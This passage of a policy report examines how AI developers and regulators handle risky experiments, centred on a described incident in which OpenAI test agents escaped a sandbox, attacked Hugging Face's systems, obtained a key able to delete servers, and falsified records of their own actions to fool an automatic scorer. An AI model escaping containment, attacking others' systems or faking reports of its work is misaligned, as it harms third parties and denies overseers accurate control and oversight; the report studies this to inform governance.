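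A company also has to predict the limit on the damage before it runs an experiment. OpenAI believed that the agents in its July test had no internet access, so it had little reason to expect any damage to Hugging Face. One of the agents then obtained a key that could have deleted working servers, and decided not to use it. If that decision limited the damage, OpenAI could not have promised the limit beforehand.

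Heelan's rule deals better with irreparable harm because it aims to prevent such harm. But nobody can give an absolute guarantee against harm, and OpenAI accepts that it cannot give one even for its offline training environment. Taken literally, the rule would end reinforcement learning on frontier models. Häggström, who thinks the companies should stop, might welcome that. If a guarantee means only that harm is very unlikely, the rule becomes a fixed limit on the probability of harm, and somebody still has to choose that limit.

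The most defensible position combines the two. Before an experiment, the developer would work out the worst damage it could cause if every barrier failed. If money could repair all of that damage and the company could pay, thezvi's rule would be enough. Otherwise, the developer would have to meet a strict limit set by somebody else or redesign the experiment. Many hacking tests would need the strict limit, because an agent that takes over a real system can usually copy private data. Even full compensation would not amount to consent, since Hugging Face, for example, might have refused to take part at any price.

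### Could the experiments wrong the AI systems?

If AI systems had interests, they would also be exposed to these experiments without having agreed to them. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims take this possibility seriously in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). They point out that AI safety researchers confine, deceive, monitor and alter their systems, and that doing the same to people or animals would raise serious ethical questions. They conclude that protecting people from AI is in moderately strong tension with protecting AI systems, and want researchers to look for measures that do both.

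In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues, without claiming to have proved it, that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism and not just on processing information. If he is right, a language model feels nothing when researchers plant a flaw in it or delete it, however distressed its writing sounds.

Asking the model would not settle the matter, because training shapes its answers, including any answer about whether it agrees to an experiment. While it remains unclear whether the model has interests, the known interests of the people at risk are a much stronger reason for caution. A developer could still easily avoid treatment that serves no research purpose. Other precautions would conflict with people's safety. Storing a flawed model instead of deleting it might respect the model's interests, if it has any,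 but someone could steal the stored copy.

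## Who outside the laboratory can check or stop a risky experiment?

An external limit on risk protects people outside the laboratory only if whoever sets it learns of an experiment in time and can stop it. California and the European Union already have frontier AI laws in force, and a New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or testing a dangerous model.

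### What the law requires before release

California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state therefore receives general information about internal risks, but may not learn about a particular experiment before it starts.

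A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. Under OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff investigate an event and compare it with the legal criteria for reporting.

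The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. But it does impose duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations belongs in this category. Providers must assess and reduce risks that may arise from such a model's development as well as its use, and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, and they may learn this before training ends.

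A company that plans to sell a model in the EU has to account for some of the dangers of developing it. A model used only inside the laboratory appears to fall outside these duties, however dangerous it is. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours.

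| Law | Notice before an experiment | Notice afterwards | Power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None, apart from regular summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days for a critical incident; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No specific power; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | None for the experiment, but notice of a model that will reach the threshold | Without undue delay for a serious incident | The Commission can require safety measures or take a model off the market |
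| New York, RAISE Act | None for the experiment | 72 hours for a critical incident | No specific power; fines |

### Which duties follow if a test damages another company?

Suppose a developer in California tests the hacking ability of an unreleased model. The model gets out of its sandbox and causes $10 million in damage to a software company, but nobody is hurt. The developer finds out a month later.

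The developer in the invented accident had no duty to announce the test. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, starting when they discover it, so a company with poor monitoring can go a long time with nothing to report. Critical incidents include those where stolen model weights or a loss of control cause death or injury, and those where harm results from a catastrophic risk (a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The invented accident is too small to fall into any of these categories.

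SB 53 also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it. The duty to report may therefore depend on whether the agent deceived its developer, and hardly at all on what it did to the victim. The July attack would be a hard case because agents falsified some records of their own actions, but did so to fool an automatic scorer rather than OpenAI's staff.

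In Europe, the developer could rely on the AI Act's exemption for research and testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well. The exemption is harder to claim if the company already sells the model. About 5% of the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

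SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the victim of an intrusion. The victim can go to the police or sue if it notices the intrusion and learns who was responsible. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack.

### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

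No public body had the job of establishing what OpenAI's agents had done, so outsiders could investigate only on terms that OpenAI accepted. OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood on 29 July. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data after early drafts of their report had gaps. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

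OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for about whether the design of the hacking test contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators had a guaranteed right to outline the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

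So that cuts would not mislead readers, the investigators stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One of the removals they noted concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model.

The inquiry was much narrower than the kind METR had asked for in July. The Decoder summarises what METR thinks a full investigation needs:

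| METR's proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that about 95% of the agents ran on |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the model's training was out of scope |
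| Weeks or months | Six days |

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement as an "excellent precedent". They think it is very valuable to bring in independent researchers while the company is still working out what happened, and they say the staff they met were forthcoming. Nobody could have forced OpenAI to let them in, so the alternative was probably an account by OpenAI alone.

Critics replied that OpenAI got the credit for an independent investigation while keeping control of it. A company that dislikes a report can refuse access after the next incident, which gives investigators a reason not to offend it. Some of these critics want AI investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. The board can demand records and testimony, and publishes its conclusions without the airline's approval. The airline and the manufacturer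 usually help because they know the aircraft best, but they do not write the findings.

The air-accident board makes recommendations, and a separate regulator decides whether to act on them. The board cannot ground aircraft itself. A similar body for AI could have examined how training produced the agents' behaviour, an inquiry that OpenAI's terms ruled out. Stopping the next experiment would still require a regulator with the power to do so.

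### Have companies let evaluators in?

An investigation after an accident also comes too late to protect the victim. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Amodei pledged such access in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

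Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

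Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is closer to the pledge. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's reports, but can ask for cuts in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of information it had to leave out and whether it thought the cut was justified.

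Anthropic gives other outside evaluators less access than it gives METR. Those in the lowest of three tiers, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautions in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

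OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. ITPro reports that, depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data and snapshots of unfinished models.

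This access is deep but narrower than an employee's. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

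Informal contact with a laboratory's staff could greatly help outside evaluators notice problems. In June some of OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about it. An evaluator who read the responders' messages might have noticed that the leaders did not know, while one who could speak only to approved researchers about an agreed topic probably would not have.

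thezvi welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers should at least be able to tell how much its findings cover. At both companies the evaluators' main power is to publish. Management still decides whether a run goes ahead.

### The White House accord and a planned standards body

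OpenAI presented its pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord in late September, committing to independent outside assessment. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Amodei has praised it but argues that a single company breaking its voluntary promises could endanger the public, according to the Greek news site InfoCom.

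Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Common standards might settle what an evaluator is entitled to see, which each company now decides for itself. But three competitors that agree to slow down together may violate competition law. thezvi notes that they would not have this problem if they were responding to a law or a lawsuit.

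### Lawsuits, official inquiries and bills

In the most direct attempt to stop development, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in late September for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. His motion relied on OpenAI's own warnings. He argued that the company called its technology a threat to human survival, said it could not stop unless the government forced it to, and had in effect asked the government "to tie them to the mast".

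A court can order a company to stop an activity without a new AI law. But a judge would have to decide whether training a model threatens Floridians with a legally recognised harm, and some observers thought the constitutional protection of free speech was an obstacle. thezvi was unsure whether the case had merit. OpenAI said it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry rather than for one company.

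California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not give a voluntary evaluator, though this may take years. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI laboratories.

Congress has considered giving the government explicit power to stop AI development. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also describes a bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems, and a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders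 and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse.

A draft bill circulated by Anthropic would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could then ask a federal judge to block a model's release or use, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

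Requiring a judge protects companies from arbitrary orders but takes time, and OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than a day. Neither power would have helped in July unless somebody had told the government about the test, and for most of that week OpenAI itself did not know what its agents were doing.

### The proposals of 30 November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei goes further than Anthropic's draft bill. He wants the law to require a risk assessment before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests, and evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company. The authorities could block training or release if a model's abilities passed set thresholds without matching safeguards. InfoCom reports that companies would stay liable for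 damage even if they followed all these rules. In the hypothetical accident, the developer would have had to assess the danger first, and the victim could still have sued.

Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. He compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction (quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26. At current speeds, training and testing probably limit the company more than that wait does.

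Anthropic's voluntary steps are hard to check from outside. Amodei says he has put off the company's next pretraining run by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and the article accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

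Other critics think the proposals are too weak even if Congress adopts them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Common Dreams reports that Casar responded to Amodei by renewing his call for a ban.

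A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. A company would also have to show that its safeguards were good enough before its models passed each new threshold of ability. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

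OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *p<sub>N</sub>*, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> · *p*<sub>2</sub> · … · *p<sub>N</sub>*)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right word a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a one in two chance would have a perplexity of 2.

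Perplexity is a single number that a company can track from one model to the next. But InfoCom reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The measure may also miss the research model's persistence, which was part of what made the July test dangerous. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one would spend days trying to escape a sandbox.

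Amodei says which decisions the authorities should be able to block. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce its limits and what part governments would play.
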